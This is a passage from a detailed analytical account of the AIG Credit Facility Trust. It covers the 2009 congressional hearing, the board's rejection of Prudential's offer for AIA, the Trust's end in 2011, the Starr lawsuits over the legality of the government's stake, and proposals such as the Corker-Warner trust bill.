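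AIG's history supports her. The board that failed to stop the swap losses had distinguished directors, including Martin Feldstein, a Harvard economist who had been President Reagan's chief economic adviser. Outside directors work part-time and learn about a company mostly from the managers they are supposed to watch. Even AIG's headquarters had incomplete information about bonuses, so a new director who asked the right question might still have been misinformed.

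The trustees seem to have understood part of this. They met the head of the board's audit committee, the company's outside auditors and its director of internal audit to review AIG's financial controls, and told Congress that this work was central to their responsibilities. They could ask the board to keep improving those controls but could not supervise the improvements themselves. The New York Fed was monitoring AIG at the same time, so it is hard to know how much credit the new directors deserve for any progress. The board's handling of a large sale in 2010, described below, is better evidence of whether it would challenge management.

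### The hearing of May 2009

On 13 May 2009 the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform questioned Liddy and then the three trustees. Edolphus Towns, the chairman, asked Liddy whether he or the New York Fed was in charge of AIG. Liddy answered that AIG's shareholders owned it and that the Federal Reserve and the Treasury were its partners. He added, "We don't do anything without reviewing it with them."

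Gerald Connolly, a Democrat from Virginia, asked who attended AIG's board meetings. Liddy said that representatives of the New York Fed, AIG's lender, came to every meeting of the board and its committees, and that the trustees, who held the majority stake, did not attend.

The trustees also had few ways to gather information themselves. Feldberg described them as "basically a staff of three," with a law firm and someone to deal with the press. They met at least once a week, usually by telephone, and at least once a month in person.

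Dennis Kucinich, a Democrat from Ohio, asked for the minutes of the trustees' meetings. Feldberg replied that he thought they were the New York Fed's property, then conceded that this "may be a little strong" and said he needed a lawyer's advice. The exchange was damaging because his first instinct was to treat the owner's records as the lender's property. When Kucinich asked whether the trustees reported to the New York Fed, Feldberg said that their regular conversations were "very much a two-way street." Kucinich then listed the reports the trustees had to send and asked why they were accountable to the New York Fed. Considine answered that they had been chosen to be "totally independent trustees."

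In their written statement, the trustees defended themselves mainly by arguing that they must not become "a shadow board or a shadow management team" and drive away good directors and managers. At the hearing, Foshee added that the last thing AIG needed was another set of outside advisers, when the company and the New York Fed already had so many.

The first part of this defense justifies not giving AIG's managers orders, but it does not explain why the trustees accepted less information than the lender had. Large shareholders often stay out of the boardroom, but they usually have their own analysts, and many have a trusted representative among the directors. The trust agreement barred the trustees from becoming directors or running the company. An observer does neither, so the trustees could probably have asked for an observer seat like the New York Fed's. The argument about cost is also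 weak. A few analysts would have cost little compared with the advisers AIG was already paying for, and they would have worked only for the owner.

Committee members also asked what the trustees had contributed to Project Destiny, AIG's plan to break itself up and repay the government over three to five years. The trustees said they had reviewed the plan and suggested improvements, but only in conversation. Towns thought they should have put some recommendations in writing, given that AIG had recently reported a quarterly loss of almost $62 billion, the largest in American corporate history.

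Feldberg said that the plan was AIG's and would take effect only if the Federal Reserve and the Treasury accepted it. This was realistic, since the plan might need more of their money. But it meant that the trustees, who held most of AIG's votes, were commenting on the company's future while the Treasury and the Federal Reserve, AIG's lender, decided whether to approve the plan.

Darrell Issa, the committee's senior Republican, asked the trustees about a harder case, in which AIG could turn its healthy insurers into separate companies and leave the debts from the rescue behind. That might benefit the shareholders at the New York Fed's expense. Foshee said the government had created a trust precisely because of this kind of conflict, and that the trustees would have to act for the shareholders. Considine was more cautious. She thought the New York Fed could not dismiss them for doing so, but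 said they would have to consider the limits of their role and respect the board's. When J. W. Verret raised the clause that set out the New York Fed's views on voting, Foshee said the trustees felt bound to consider those views but not to follow them.

These were good answers to a hypothetical question, but none of the trustees described an actual disagreement with the New York Fed, which would have been more convincing. They had held the shares for only ten weeks, so they may not have had one yet.

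Marcy Kaptur, another Ohio Democrat, was more interested in the trustees' connections. Feldberg told her that he still owned stock in Barclays, which had received $8.5 billion in payments connected with AIG. Foshee named Goldman Sachs, Deutsche Bank and Bank of America, all of which had been AIG counterparties, among El Paso's bankers. Kaptur called the whole arrangement "an inside deal from the beginning," and Foshee objected that he was from Texas.

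The banks had received most of this money before the trustees took office, so the trustees could not have arranged those payments. Feldberg's shares are still a fair reason to criticize the trust agreement, which did not stop a trustee from having a financial interest in AIG's trading partners. AIG continued to deal with large banks while it wound down Financial Products.

Towns closed the hearing by telling the trustees that it was not clear to him "exactly what you do." He asked again for their minutes.

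### A congressman asks the trustees to intervene

At the hearing, Issa had called the Trust an "inherently unconstitutional, unaccountable entity." Two weeks later, in *Letter from Issa to AIG Trustees*, Issa (2009) urged the trustees to consider arbitration in AIG's lawsuits with Hank Greenberg, who had run the company until 2005. The litigation had already cost an estimated $100 million, and Issa thought a quick settlement would save taxpayers money and make AIG easier to value. Greenberg had said he was willing to accept binding arbitration.

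Liddy had explained at the hearing that AIG preferred a trial because the largest case was due in court in June, AIG hoped to recover about $4 billion, and earlier attempts at mediation had failed. The jury ruled against AIG, and Issa wrote to the trustees again on 10 July. *Second Letter from Issa to AIG Trustees* (Issa, 2009) quoted *Time* magazine's remark that AIG's taxpayer owners could wave goodbye to another $4 billion. AIG and Greenberg settled their remaining disputes that November.

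Issa's advice looks sensible in hindsight, and he asked the trustees only to consider it. But a company's managers and directors are responsible for running its lawsuits, and he was asking the trustees, as shareholders, to press them in a dispute involving a prominent former chief executive. A trust does not stop politicians from making such requests, though it can give the recipients a reason to say that the decision is not theirs, which is how the trustees had described their role.

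### From Liddy to Benmosche

Liddy announced in May 2009 that he wanted to leave, after eight months running AIG and two bruising appearances before Congress. He advised the board to split his job between a chairman who understood government and a chief executive willing to commit up to five years.

A source told Zuill that Dammerman led the search. Officials had put him on the board in November 2008, so they had an indirect link to the choice. But by then he was one of eleven directors, and most of the others had joined in June through the Trust's votes.

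The board chose Robert Benmosche as chief executive, and he took over on 10 August. According to Risk.net's *New CEO for AIG*, he had been chairman and chief executive of the insurer MetLife from 1998 until he retired in 2006, and a director of the bank Credit Suisse since 2002. Golub became chairman, so the board had split the two roles as Liddy advised.

AIG's choice of a new chief executive in 2009 had little in common with the one in September 2008. In 2008, Treasury officials picked Liddy within hours, and AIG's directors approved him because they needed the loan. In 2009, Liddy chose to leave, a director ran the search, and the board had more than two months to find a successor. The urgency of the rescue explains part of the difference, since no board could have conducted a proper search that week.

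Officials still had some influence in 2009. New York Fed staff attended the board's meetings, AIG depended on public money, and Feinberg, the Treasury's special master, had to approve the new chief executive's pay. But the directors appointed the chief executive, as they do at most public companies.

Benmosche was also less compliant than someone an official might have chosen. He soon told employees that AIG would not rush to sell businesses at poor prices, whereas a lender that wanted its money back quickly might have preferred someone more eager to sell. By November he was threatening to resign over Feinberg's pay limits.

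### The failed sale of AIA to Prudential

AIA, which sold life insurance across Asia, was one of AIG's most valuable businesses. Considine had called it one of the company's "gems." In December 2009 AIG moved AIA and another foreign life insurer, ALICO, into two new holding companies. The New York Fed took preferred interests in them worth $25 billion and reduced AIG's debt by the same amount. About $16 billion of the preferred interests were in AIA, so the New York Fed had a direct claim on the money from any sale.

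On 1 March 2010 the British insurer Prudential (unrelated to the American company of the same name) agreed to buy AIA for $35.5 billion. It would pay $25 billion in cash and the rest in its own securities. The sale would have let AIG repay a large part of its debt at once. But Prudential needed its shareholders to approve the deal by a three-quarters majority, and many of them thought the price was much too high. In late May Prudential asked AIG to accept about $30.4 billion instead.

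AIG's board refused, and the deal collapsed in early June. The trustees did not vote on it, because the decision belonged to the directors.

According to press reports at the time, Benmosche was willing to take the lower price but lost to Golub and most of the other directors, who thought AIA was worth more. Benmosche told the board that he could not work with Golub. In July Golub resigned, explaining that a chairman was easier to replace than a chief executive. Steve Miller, another of the 2009 nominees, replaced him as chairman.

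It is less clear what officials wanted. As a lender, the New York Fed had good reason to favor a quick sale, because even the lower price would have covered its $16 billion interest in AIA and left more cash to repay its main loan. The government, as an owner, had more reason to hold out, since selling a good business too cheaply would reduce the value of its AIG shares. Alvarez had described this conflict between lender and owner, and the directors acted as an owner would want.

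The vote is good evidence that the new board would overrule its chief executive on the year's largest decision, which counts against Sharpe's prediction. It is much weaker evidence that the board would defy the Treasury or the New York Fed, because it is not clear that either had pressed the directors to accept the offer. The New York Fed could probably have used its rights as a lender to block a sale it disliked, but it had no obvious way to force one.

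The refusal turned out well. In October 2010 AIG sold about two-thirds of AIA on the Hong Kong stock exchange for $20.5 billion, and in 2012 it sold the rest in three stages for roughly $14.5 billion. The total of about $35 billion was close to Prudential's original price and well above the reduced one. But AIG had to wait more than two years for the full amount. The directors could not have known in June 2010 that markets would hold up, and their refusal would have looked reckless if Asian share prices had fallen that summer.

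### How the Trust ended

In April 2010 AIG's board created a Government Repayment Committee, made up only of outside directors, to work out how to repay the public. According to the New Bagehot Project, the committee met weekly, and the trustees worked with it and took part in the negotiations between AIG and the government. On 30 September the two sides agreed on a plan with three main parts:

- AIG would repay everything it owed under the September 2008 loan, using cash from the AIA flotation and from the sale of ALICO to MetLife.
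- The Treasury would exchange its TARP preferred shares for common shares. It would also take over most of what remained of the New York Fed's interests in the AIA and ALICO holding companies, paying for them with TARP money that it had promised AIG but not yet spent.
- The Trust would convert its stake into common shares and give them to the Treasury.

The plan got the New York Fed out of AIG faster than it got the government out. AIG repaid about $21 billion of the loan with its own cash, but the Treasury paid roughly another $20 billion for the New York Fed's interests in the holding companies, and AIG had to repay the Treasury later.

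Private lenders were willing to finance AIG again once it no longer owed the New York Fed. AIG reported in a securities filing that banks led by JPMorgan had agreed in December 2010 to provide two credit lines of $1.5 billion each and a $1.3 billion facility for its property insurance business. The money would be available only if AIG repaid the New York Fed and recovered its collateral by the end of March 2011.

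The main contract let the banks demand repayment if anyone other than the Treasury or the New York Fed acquired more than 35 percent of AIG's votes. The banks also accepted those two electing AIG's directors. Evidently they either did not see government ownership as a danger to their loans or thought it made the loans safer.

AIG repaid the loan on 14 January 2011. The Trust then converted its 100,000 preferred shares into 562,868,096 common shares and transferred them to the Treasury. The Treasury received about 1.1 billion more in exchange for its own preferred shares, bringing its stake to about 92 percent of the company. AIG's other shareholders, who had held roughly a fifth of the votes, now held about 8 percent.

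The trust agreement also required the trustees to write a plan for selling the stake, and they met regularly during 2010 to discuss one. The New Bagehot Project found no sign that they finished it. The Treasury, not the trustees, decided when to sell.

After the Trust ended in January 2011, the New York Fed was no longer AIG's lender, so the lender and the owner no longer needed to be kept separate. But the government had also justified the Trust as a way to avoid the conflicts of interest that would arise if the Treasury controlled AIG, and that reason still applied. The Treasury, a political department, now held more of the company than the trustees ever had, and it kept a majority until September 2012. Officials seem to have regarded direct ownership as acceptable for a company that was recovering and that they intended to sell.

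### What the government earned from the Trust's shares

The Treasury sold its AIG shares in six public offerings between May 2011 and December 2012. According to the New Bagehot Project, the Treasury received about $51.6 billion, a gain of $4.1 billion. The shares from the Trust brought in nearly $17.6 billion of that total, or around $31 each.

The Trust had paid only $500,000 for its stake, so almost all of the $17.6 billion was gain. If the Treasury's common shares as a whole made $4.1 billion, the shares it had acquired through TARP must have lost about $13.5 billion. The Treasury made money on AIG's stock only because its total included the Trust's shares.

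The government gained $22.7 billion on the whole rescue, of which $17.7 billion was the Federal Reserve's and $5.0 billion the Treasury's. The $17.6 billion from the Trust's shares is counted in the Treasury's part, where losses on the TARP investment offset most of it. The Federal Reserve's gain is nearly the same amount, but it came from interest and fees on its loans and from companies such as Maiden Lane III.

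These figures don't measure how well the trustees did their job. The value of the stake depended on the recovery of financial markets, $182 billion of public support, AIG's managers and directors, and the decision in September 2008 to demand almost 80 percent of the company. The trustees can claim some credit for the directors who refused to sell AIA cheaply, but the officials who wrote the terms of the loan contributed far more to the $17.6 billion. AIG's former shareholders argued in court that the government had no right to that money.

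## What the courts said about the trust's independence

Starr International, the private company of AIG's former chief executive Hank Greenberg, was one of AIG's largest shareholders at the time of the rescue and led the legal challenge to the government's stake. On 21 November 2011 it filed a lawsuit in New York accusing the New York Fed of abusing its control over AIG, and another in Washington accusing the United States of taking the shareholders' property. The New York judge read the trust agreement and dismissed the case before trial. The Washington judge heard 37 days of evidence and decided that the Trust was independent only on paper. Appeals courts later decided both cases on other grounds, so neither judge's view of the Trust became binding law.

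### The New York ruling, based on the agreement's text

Starr had to show that the New York Fed had controlled AIG. Under the law of Delaware, where AIG was incorporated, a party that controls a company owes a fiduciary duty to its other shareholders, but an ordinary lender does not. Starr argued that the New York Fed had controlled AIG since September 2008 and had used that control to pay AIG's swap counterparties in full, keep most of the profit from Maiden Lane III and secure the government's common shares. Starr wanted $25 billion, according to the law firm Steptoe's summary, *Starr lawsuit against NY Fed over AIG bailout dismissed*.

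Engelmayer (2012), in *Starr International Co. v. Federal Reserve Bank*, ruled on the New York Fed's motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge hears no witnesses, assumes that the facts in the complaint are true, and decides whether they would amount to a valid claim. The judge can also read contracts that the complaint relies on, so Engelmayer's description of the Trust came from Starr's allegations and the trust agreement.

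The agreement's wording supported the New York Fed's case. Engelmayer cited the clauses that gave the trustees discretion over the shares, required them to use their own judgment and kept recent officials off AIG's board. Two trustees had previous ties to the New York Fed, but he noted that neither was associated with it when the Trust began.

He concluded that Starr had not plausibly shown control. ThinkAdvisor's *Fed wins AIG suit* (2012) quotes his remark that the complaint described "government treachery worthy of an Oliver Stone movie." He also rejected the argument that AIG's directors had been forced to accept the loan, writing that "even a choice between a rock and a hard place is still a choice."

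One weakness of the ruling is that it relied on the text of the agreement, which showed that the New York Fed had no right to dictate most of the trustees' votes, but not whether the trustees deferred to it anyway. Still, Starr had to offer facts suggesting that they did. Even proof of this would not have helped with Starr's largest complaint, which concerned the swap payments of November 2008, four months before the trustees received any shares.

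Steptoe reports that the judge had a second reason for dismissing the case: even if the New York Fed had controlled AIG, Delaware's rules on fiduciary duty would not have applied to the rescue. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on that ground in January 2014. Greenwald's *Starr International Co., Inc. v. Federal Reserve Bank of New York* summarizes the decision as holding that state fiduciary law did not bind the New York Fed while it acted for the federal government to stabilize the economy. A fiduciary has to put a company's shareholders first, but the New York Fed was trying to protect the whole financial system, sometimes at those shareholders' expense.

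The appeals court therefore did not have to decide who had controlled AIG, or whether Engelmayer had read the trust agreement correctly. Its reasoning also meant that the New York Fed owed AIG's minority shareholders no duty under state law, however much control it had, while the trustees believed that they owed their duties to the Treasury. Law & Liberty's *Is the Federal Reserve a philosopher king or servant of the treasury?*, a commentary published at the time, said the 2012 ruling was right but raised "very troublesome questions" about the rule of law.

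### The Washington ruling, based on a trial

In the Washington case, Starr asked whether the government had the power to demand AIG's shares. It made two alternative claims under the Fifth Amendment, a taking and an illegal exaction, because the same act cannot be both. A taking occurs when officials use their legal authority to take private property for public use, which the government must pay for, while an illegal exaction occurs when they demand money or property without legal authority. Nearly 275,000 other AIG shareholders joined the case.

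The trial produced far more evidence than Engelmayer had seen. Wheeler heard 36 witnesses, including Paulson, Geithner, Bernanke and two of the original trustees. The government also lost the right to keep much of its legal advice secret, because it argued that the stake was lawful and called its own lawyers from Davis Polk to testify. Many of the candid emails about the rescue became public as a result. In one, sent the day after the rescue, a Davis Polk lawyer wrote that the government was "on thin ice and they know it," but wondered who would challenge it.

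Wheeler decided that the government had no authority to take the shares. Section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to charge interest on an emergency loan, but he found nothing there or elsewhere in the Federal Reserve Act that allowed it to demand shares in the borrower as well. The government cited the Board of Governors' power under the section to attach "limitations, restrictions, and regulations" to a loan, and the reserve banks' "incidental" powers needed for banking. Wheeler replied that an incidental power can only help carry out a power that Congress has granted.

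Wheeler relied partly on a 1960 case about two ships. Their owner needed an official's permission to sell them abroad, and the official demanded $20,000 for it. The official could refuse permission, but the court held that he had no authority to charge for it. In Wheeler's view, the Federal Reserve could likewise refuse AIG a loan but could not demand shares in return for one. He added that the directors' acceptance of the terms was no defense, because a citizen's consent cannot give officials a power that Congress has withheld.

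The history of Section 13(3) also supported him. The Federal Reserve made 123 loans under it between 1932 and 1936, to borrowers including a typewriter company and a vegetable grower. One borrower, L.N. Renault and Sons, pledged collateral that included 5,000 shares in a brewing company. A lender returns collateral when the borrower repays, but AIG did not get its stock back when it repaid. Wheeler found no other Section 13(3) loan for which the Federal Reserve had demanded ownership.

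### "Form over substance"

The government could still argue that the Federal Reserve had never owned the shares, because the trustees did. Starr had answered this in its *Corrected Proposed Findings of Fact* (2014), arguing that the Trust "did not cure" the lack of authority. Wheeler agreed and called the Trust "a classic elevation of form over substance." His reasons fall into three groups:

- Officials had created the Trust to get around the legal limits on owning shares, and they did so four months after they had taken control of AIG.
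- The New York Fed chose trustees with long ties to the Federal Reserve, and it could remove them for misconduct. The Treasury was the only beneficiary, and Baxter had said that the trustees "should not care about the AIG minority shareholders."
- The New York Fed controlled AIG in practice, through a chief executive chosen by the government, "carefully selected board members" and hundreds of advisers.

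The first group is the strongest, and it does not depend on how the trustees behaved. If officials had no right to demand the shares, they could not gain that right by asking AIG to give the shares to somebody else for the Treasury's benefit. The shareholders would have lost just as much of the company however independent the three trustees were.

The evidence that the government controlled AIG in practice is a weaker argument against the Trust's independence. The government chose Liddy, and the New York Fed sent its advisers to AIG, months before the Trust held any shares, so neither fact shows how the trustees used their votes. The trustees later chose most of the new directors after consulting the New York Fed, but Wheeler did not identify any candidate the New York Fed had imposed on them or any vote it had dictated.

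Expert witnesses also disagreed about control. Luigi Zingales, an economist who testified for Starr, argued that the government had "effective economic control" of AIG from 16 September 2008 until well after the middle of 2009. He thought the Trust did not change this, for much the same reasons Wheeler gave. Robert Daines, who testified for the government, replied that this kind of control was little evidence of whether AIG's board had acted in the shareholders' interests, and did not mean the government's conditions had left AIG worse off. Daines had a point, but his testimony, as Wheeler summarized it, did not defend the trustees' independence.

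The two judges' conclusions are easier to reconcile than their language suggests, because a trust can be independent of a central bank and still hold shares for the government. Engelmayer had to decide whether the New York Fed controlled AIG, and it helped the New York Fed that the trustees served the Treasury, a separate body. In the Washington case, the defendant was the United States, and the same fact counted against it because the Treasury is part of the government.

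### Why the shareholders received no money

Starr won on the legality of the stake but received no damages. Its damages expert, S. P. Kothari, had valued the stake at about $35.4 billion. He started from AIG's share price of $3.31 on 24 September 2008, the first trading day when investors knew all the important terms of the loan.

Wheeler objected that the $85 billion loan had propped up that price. He also refused to award the money that the government later made from the shares, because earlier cases measured compensation by the owner's loss, not the government's gain. To find the loss, he asked what the shares would have been worth if the government had done nothing. AIG would have gone bankrupt within days, and its shareholders would probably have lost everything. He quoted an adviser who told AIG's board in 2008 that 20 percent of something was better than 100 percent of nothing.

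Whether the shareholders lost anything depends on the comparison. Starr's shares were clearly worth more after the rescue than they would have been in a bankruptcy, but they were worth less than if the New York Fed had made the same loan and charged only interest. The second comparison fits the finding that the loan was lawful and the demand for shares was not. Still, AIG had no right to a loan on any terms, and officials might not have offered one without the stake, so it is hard to say that the shareholders lost something they would otherwise have had.

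Wheeler was uneasy about his own result. He wrote that a government rescuing a company from bankruptcy "can essentially impose whatever terms it wishes" without fear of paying damages.

### The 2017 appeal

Both sides appealed, Starr to win damages and the government to overturn the finding that it had acted illegally. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which was not a defendant in the Washington case, filed its own brief, *FRBNY Amicus Brief in Federal Circuit* (2015), citing Engelmayer's ruling.

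On 9 May 2017, in *Starr International Company, Inc. v. United States* (Prost and Wallach, 2017), three appeals judges ordered the dismissal of Starr's claims about the stake. Chief Judge Prost, writing for the majority, decided that the claims belonged to AIG and not to its shareholders. Wallach agreed with the result but gave different reasons.

Prost's reasoning depended on the difference between taking somebody's shares and issuing new ones. If a company with 100 shares issues 400 more to a newcomer for almost nothing, the original shareholders keep their 100 shares but now own only a fifth of the company. Starr argued that this was no different from seizing four out of every five shares. Prost answered that the company had sold its stock too cheaply, so the company should recover the money. The shareholders' loss follows from the company's, and under Delaware law the right to sue normally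 belongs to the company.

Delaware law makes an exception when a controlling shareholder uses its power to have a company issue it too many shares. Prost ruled that the exception did not apply to AIG, because in September 2008 the government was an outside lender with enormous bargaining power. The government was not yet a shareholder, and Starr had not shown that it was already directing the company. The ruling rejected an important part of Starr's account of control, but it concerned a period before the Trust existed, so it did not decide whether the trustees were independent.

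The majority then vacated, or canceled, the ruling that the stake was illegal. It did not decide whether Section 13(3) allowed the Federal Reserve to take shares, and it endorsed only the trial judge's undisputed findings. His description of the Trust is still the detailed opinion of a judge who heard the witnesses, but later courts do not have to follow it.

AIG could have brought the claim itself, but its board refused when Starr asked. Steve Miller, whom the Trust had helped elect in 2009, was chairman at the time. The government had therefore chosen or approved some of the people who decided whether to sue it. Courts can let a shareholder sue on a company's behalf if its directors cannot judge the matter impartially. In 2013, however, the trial court found no good reason to doubt AIG's board, and Starr did not appeal. The directors also had respectable reasons to refuse, since a lawsuit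 would have been expensive and the rescue had saved their company.

Wallach agreed that the case had to end, but he would also have held that the government was allowed to take the stake. Section 13(3) required a loan to be "secured to the satisfaction" of the reserve bank, and he thought this gave the New York Fed wide discretion over the form of security, including shares. He also cited a regulation that let national banks accept stock warrants as part of the price of a loan.

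These arguments are not very convincing. The AIG stake was not ordinary security for a loan, because the government kept it after AIG repaid the loan. The regulation covered warrants only if the bank did not exercise them, whereas the Trust's shares carried votes immediately. Wallach made a better point about the evidence. Some of the memoranda Wheeler quoted against the Federal Reserve were drafts by junior lawyers, and Alvarez, its general counsel, had crossed out passages saying it could not hold voting shares.

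Starr asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, and the Court declined in March 2018. Its refusal does not mean that it agreed with the lower-court judges. No court has therefore given a final answer on whether the stake was legal or whether the Trust could have made it legal.

### The promised class vote and the reverse stock split

The 2017 court did rule on one claim that involved the Trust's votes, about how the government converted its preferred shares into common shares it could sell.

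AIG's charter allowed 5 billion common shares, and the company had already issued or reserved about 3 billion. Even if the Trust had received all the rest, it would have owned only 40 percent of the common stock, about half of what the Credit Agreement had promised. To create more common shares, AIG had to amend its charter, and Delaware law required the common shareholders to approve that change in a separate class vote. The Trust held preferred shares, so it could not take part in that vote.

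On 4 November 2008, a group of shareholders filed *Walker v. AIG* in a Delaware court to protect that class vote. Huebner, the Davis Polk partner, called the complaint "potentially serious," and two days later lawyers at the Board of Governors concluded that the statute seemed to support the shareholders. On 7 November, AIG told the court that it agreed. Officials amended the Credit Agreement to promise the class vote, and the court recorded AIG's position in an order in February 2009.

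The common shareholders got their vote at AIG's annual meeting, held on 30 June 2009 according to the company's notice. AIG asked them to raise the limit from 5 billion to 9.225 billion shares, and they refused. Wheeler wrote that they never had a class vote on increasing the number of shares, but Engelmayer and Prost both described the 2009 vote. Wheeler was either mistaken or thinking only of the larger increase, to 19 billion shares, mentioned in the Credit Agreement.

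At the same meeting, shareholders approved a reverse stock split, which combined every 20 common shares into one. It reduced the issued shares from about 3 billion to about 150 million but left the limit at 5 billion. About 4.85 billion shares were then available to issue, many more than the Trust needed, so in January 2011 it was able to convert its whole stake without a class vote.

AIG had literally kept its promise from the *Walker* case, because it never raised the limit on common shares. But the shareholders who brought that case had wanted to stop the government from converting its stake without their consent, and the stock split made their consent unnecessary.

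Accounts conflict on whether the trustees took part in the stock split. Wheeler wrote in one passage that they did not, and in another that the preferred shareholders voted for it. The second account is almost certainly right. According to AIG's proxy statement, as Engelmayer described it, the common shares and the Trust's shares were to vote on the split together, and the Trust held all the preferred shares that could vote. The Yale case study of the Trust also reports that the trustees voted on every proposal at the meeting except the one to raise the limit. Wheeler's first passage may mean that the trustees did not help design the split.

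The trust agreement did not tell the trustees how to vote on the split, so they were free to oppose it. Supporting it helped the Treasury by making the stake easier to sell. The trustees had enough votes to pass it alone, but they did not need to override the other shareholders, since 85 percent of the common shares voted, including Starr's, were also in favor.

Starr later argued that the government had designed the split to get around the class vote. It pointed out that the 20-to-one ratio was higher than AIG needed, that AIG had never explained why the split left the 5 billion limit unchanged, and that the vote took place on the last possible day. The New York Stock Exchange normally removes companies whose shares trade below $1 for too long. AIG's shares had fallen below that level, and the exchange's temporary suspension of the rule ended on 30 June.

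The evidence for an innocent explanation was stronger. David Herzog, AIG's finance chief, testified that he had proposed the split because he was worried about losing the listing, and AIG's lawyers had drafted the proposal by December 2008. Witnesses said the idea of exchanging the Trust's shares for common stock arose during the 2010 exit negotiations. Wheeler rejected Starr's claim, and in 2017 the appeals court upheld that part of his ruling. Prost thought the gap of more than a year between the split and the exchange made a plan less likely. But her court asked only whether Wheeler had made a clear error, and she accepted that another judge could have read the evidence differently.

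According to a footnote in her opinion, the government did not contest Starr's right to sue over the split, because nobody disputed that the government was by then AIG's "majority controlling shareholder." Yet the Trust legally owned the shares in June 2009. The concession shows that the government's own lawyers did not insist on the separation between the government and the Trust on the question of who could be sued. It does not prove that officials told the trustees how to vote.

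### How Congress changed Section 13(3)

In July 2010, while the Trust still held its shares, Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, which barred the kind of emergency loan that officials had used to rescue AIG. The Federal Reserve can now make emergency loans only through programs with "broad-based eligibility," and a program meant to save a single company from bankruptcy does not qualify. Rules it adopted in 2015 require each program to have at least five eligible borrowers. Insolvent companies cannot borrow, and the Treasury secretary must approve each program in advance.

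The New York Fed could not lawfully make the AIG loan today, so it could not use such a loan to obtain shares for a trust. The Treasury secretary, a member of the president's cabinet, must also now approve emergency lending, which gives the Treasury a formal veto it lacked in 2008.

Dodd-Frank did not say whether the Federal Reserve may ask for shares when it lends through a broader program. Prost noted that the Federal Reserve must report any "items of value" it receives for an emergency loan, and that a law passed in October 2008 already required it to tell Congress about "warrants or any other potential equity." A duty to report equity does not authorize the Federal Reserve to take it, and lawmakers passed the 2008 requirement just after watching the Federal Reserve demand most of AIG. A supporter of the AIG stake could still argue that Congress would not have asked for such reports if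 it thought the practice was illegal.

A future government that wanted control of one company would therefore normally have to go to Congress first, as the Treasury did for TARP. If Congress gave a department the money and the power to own shares, officials would not legally need a trust and would have to justify one as a way of limiting political influence.

The government also could not count on avoiding damages as it did with AIG. Unlike AIG's shareholders, the owners of a healthy company would have something to lose, and the company could sue for damages if officials took control of it without authority.

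## Other ways of holding a government's shares at arm's length

A trust was only one of several ways governments tried to keep politics out of the companies they rescued in 2008 and 2009. The US Treasury held minority stakes in Citigroup and Chrysler and nonvoting shares in 707 banks (Davidoff 2011). Senators Bob Corker and Mark Warner wanted Congress to create a trust for the largest stakes, but the Treasury owned its shares directly and promised to use few of its votes. Britain put its bank shares in UK Financial Investments, a separate company owned by the British Treasury.

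### The Corker-Warner bill

Corker, a Republican, and Warner, a Democrat, introduced the TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act on 17 June 2009. Warner described it in a Senate speech five days later, printed in the Congressional Record (2009). The bill would put the government's shares in a private company under three trustees appointed by the president if the government owned more than 20 percent of the company. The trustees would work without pay, owe a fiduciary duty to taxpayers, and sell all the shares by the end of 2011, though that deadline could be extended briefly. Warner expected the bill to cover AIG, Citigroup and General Motors (GM).

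He argued that Americans did not know when TARP would end, how much of their money they would get back, or whether politicians would interfere in the companies. A trust with one financial goal and a fixed end date would address all three concerns. Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democratic cosponsor, made a similar case, and her office called the bill "a responsible exit strategy." In September, the Congressional Oversight Panel advised the Treasury to consider an independent trust for its GM and Chrysler shares, and Senator Mark Warner's office (2009) publicized the advice.

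Supporters introduced revised versions that month. The U.S. House of Representatives' version, the *TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act of 2009* (2009), lowered the threshold to 15 percent and gave the trustees a senior official's salary. It also barred the Treasury from spending more TARP money until it handed over the shares.

In some ways this was a better design than the AIG trust. The trustees would have had one purpose, to maximize the company's profitability and the taxpayers' return, and no lender would have given them written advice about repaying its loan. They would not have needed anyone's approval to sell before the deadline. The bill also said that they owed their duty to "the American taxpayer," which met one of J. W. Verret's objections to the AIG agreement. Verret (2009) wrote in *Treasury Inc* that one of his recommendations had helped the senators draft the bill.

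But the trustees would have been closer to the president than the AIG trustees were. The president would have chosen them without needing Senate confirmation. The text barred elected and appointed officials from serving, but not a president's friends or donors. Its rule on removal was contradictory, since trustees would "serve at the pleasure of the President" but lose their jobs only for breaching their fiduciary duties. The first phrase normally means that a president can dismiss someone for any reason. A court might well have applied the narrower rule, but a trustee dismissed for resisting the White House would have had to sue to get that ruling.

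The duty to taxpayers would also have been hard to enforce. American courts rarely let people sue over government decisions just because they pay taxes, and the bill did not give taxpayers a right to sue.

The House bill may not have covered the government's largest AIG stake. It applied to stakes the government held because of aid under the TARP law, while the AIG trust's shares came from the Federal Reserve's loan. The Treasury secretary could not have transferred those shares anyway, because the three AIG trustees owned them.

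The fixed sale date was probably the riskiest provision. Under the House bill, the trustees could keep the shares after 24 December 2011 only if they told Congress that selling would not maximize the return and Congress passed a joint resolution within 15 days. The bill fixed the resolution's wording in advance, so members could not attach demands to it, though they could still have traded their votes for favors. According to a separate House resolution, a schedule set in advance "could create problems" for the government's shares in car companies.

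Later prices support that warning. AIG's shares traded at about $23 in late December 2011, and the Treasury sold its last shares a year later for $32.50. Selling everything by the deadline would probably have cost taxpayers billions of dollars, and buyers who knew the date could have waited for the price to fall. But a deadline also makes it harder for officials to keep a company just because they are used to controlling it.

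The Treasury's stated objection to a trust was that the TARP law prohibited one, according to *Troubled Asset Relief Program* (Brown and Clowers, 2009), testimony by two GAO officials. The law allowed the Treasury to set up bodies to hold assets "subject to the supervision of the Secretary," whereas trustees normally supervise the assets themselves. Geithner had apparently been less worried about this earlier in 2009, when he announced plans for a trust to hold bank shares. The Treasury's reading of the law was a reason to ask Congress to change it rather than an argument against trusts, and the bill would have made that change by letting the secretary delegate management to a private body.

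Congress never voted on the proposal, so the trustees' independence was never tested. The original Senate bill and the September version both died in the Banking Committee, according to LegiScan's *TARP Recipient Ownership Trust Act of 2009* (2009). The House bill attracted 16 Republican and three Democratic cosponsors, by ProPublica's (2009) count, but went no further.

### The Treasury's promise to be a passive owner

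The Treasury owned its shares in Citigroup, Chrysler and GM directly. The officials who managed them answered to the Treasury secretary, and through the secretary to the president. On 31 May 2009 the administration published four principles for these stakes, set out in the U.S. Treasury's *FACT SHEET* (2009):

- The government would sell its shares as soon as practicable.
- It could set conditions before giving a company substantial help, including changes to the board.
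- Once those conditions were in place, it would manage its stake "in a hands-off, commercial manner," and no government employees would serve on the boards or work for the companies.
- It would vote only on core matters, such as electing directors and approving major transactions.

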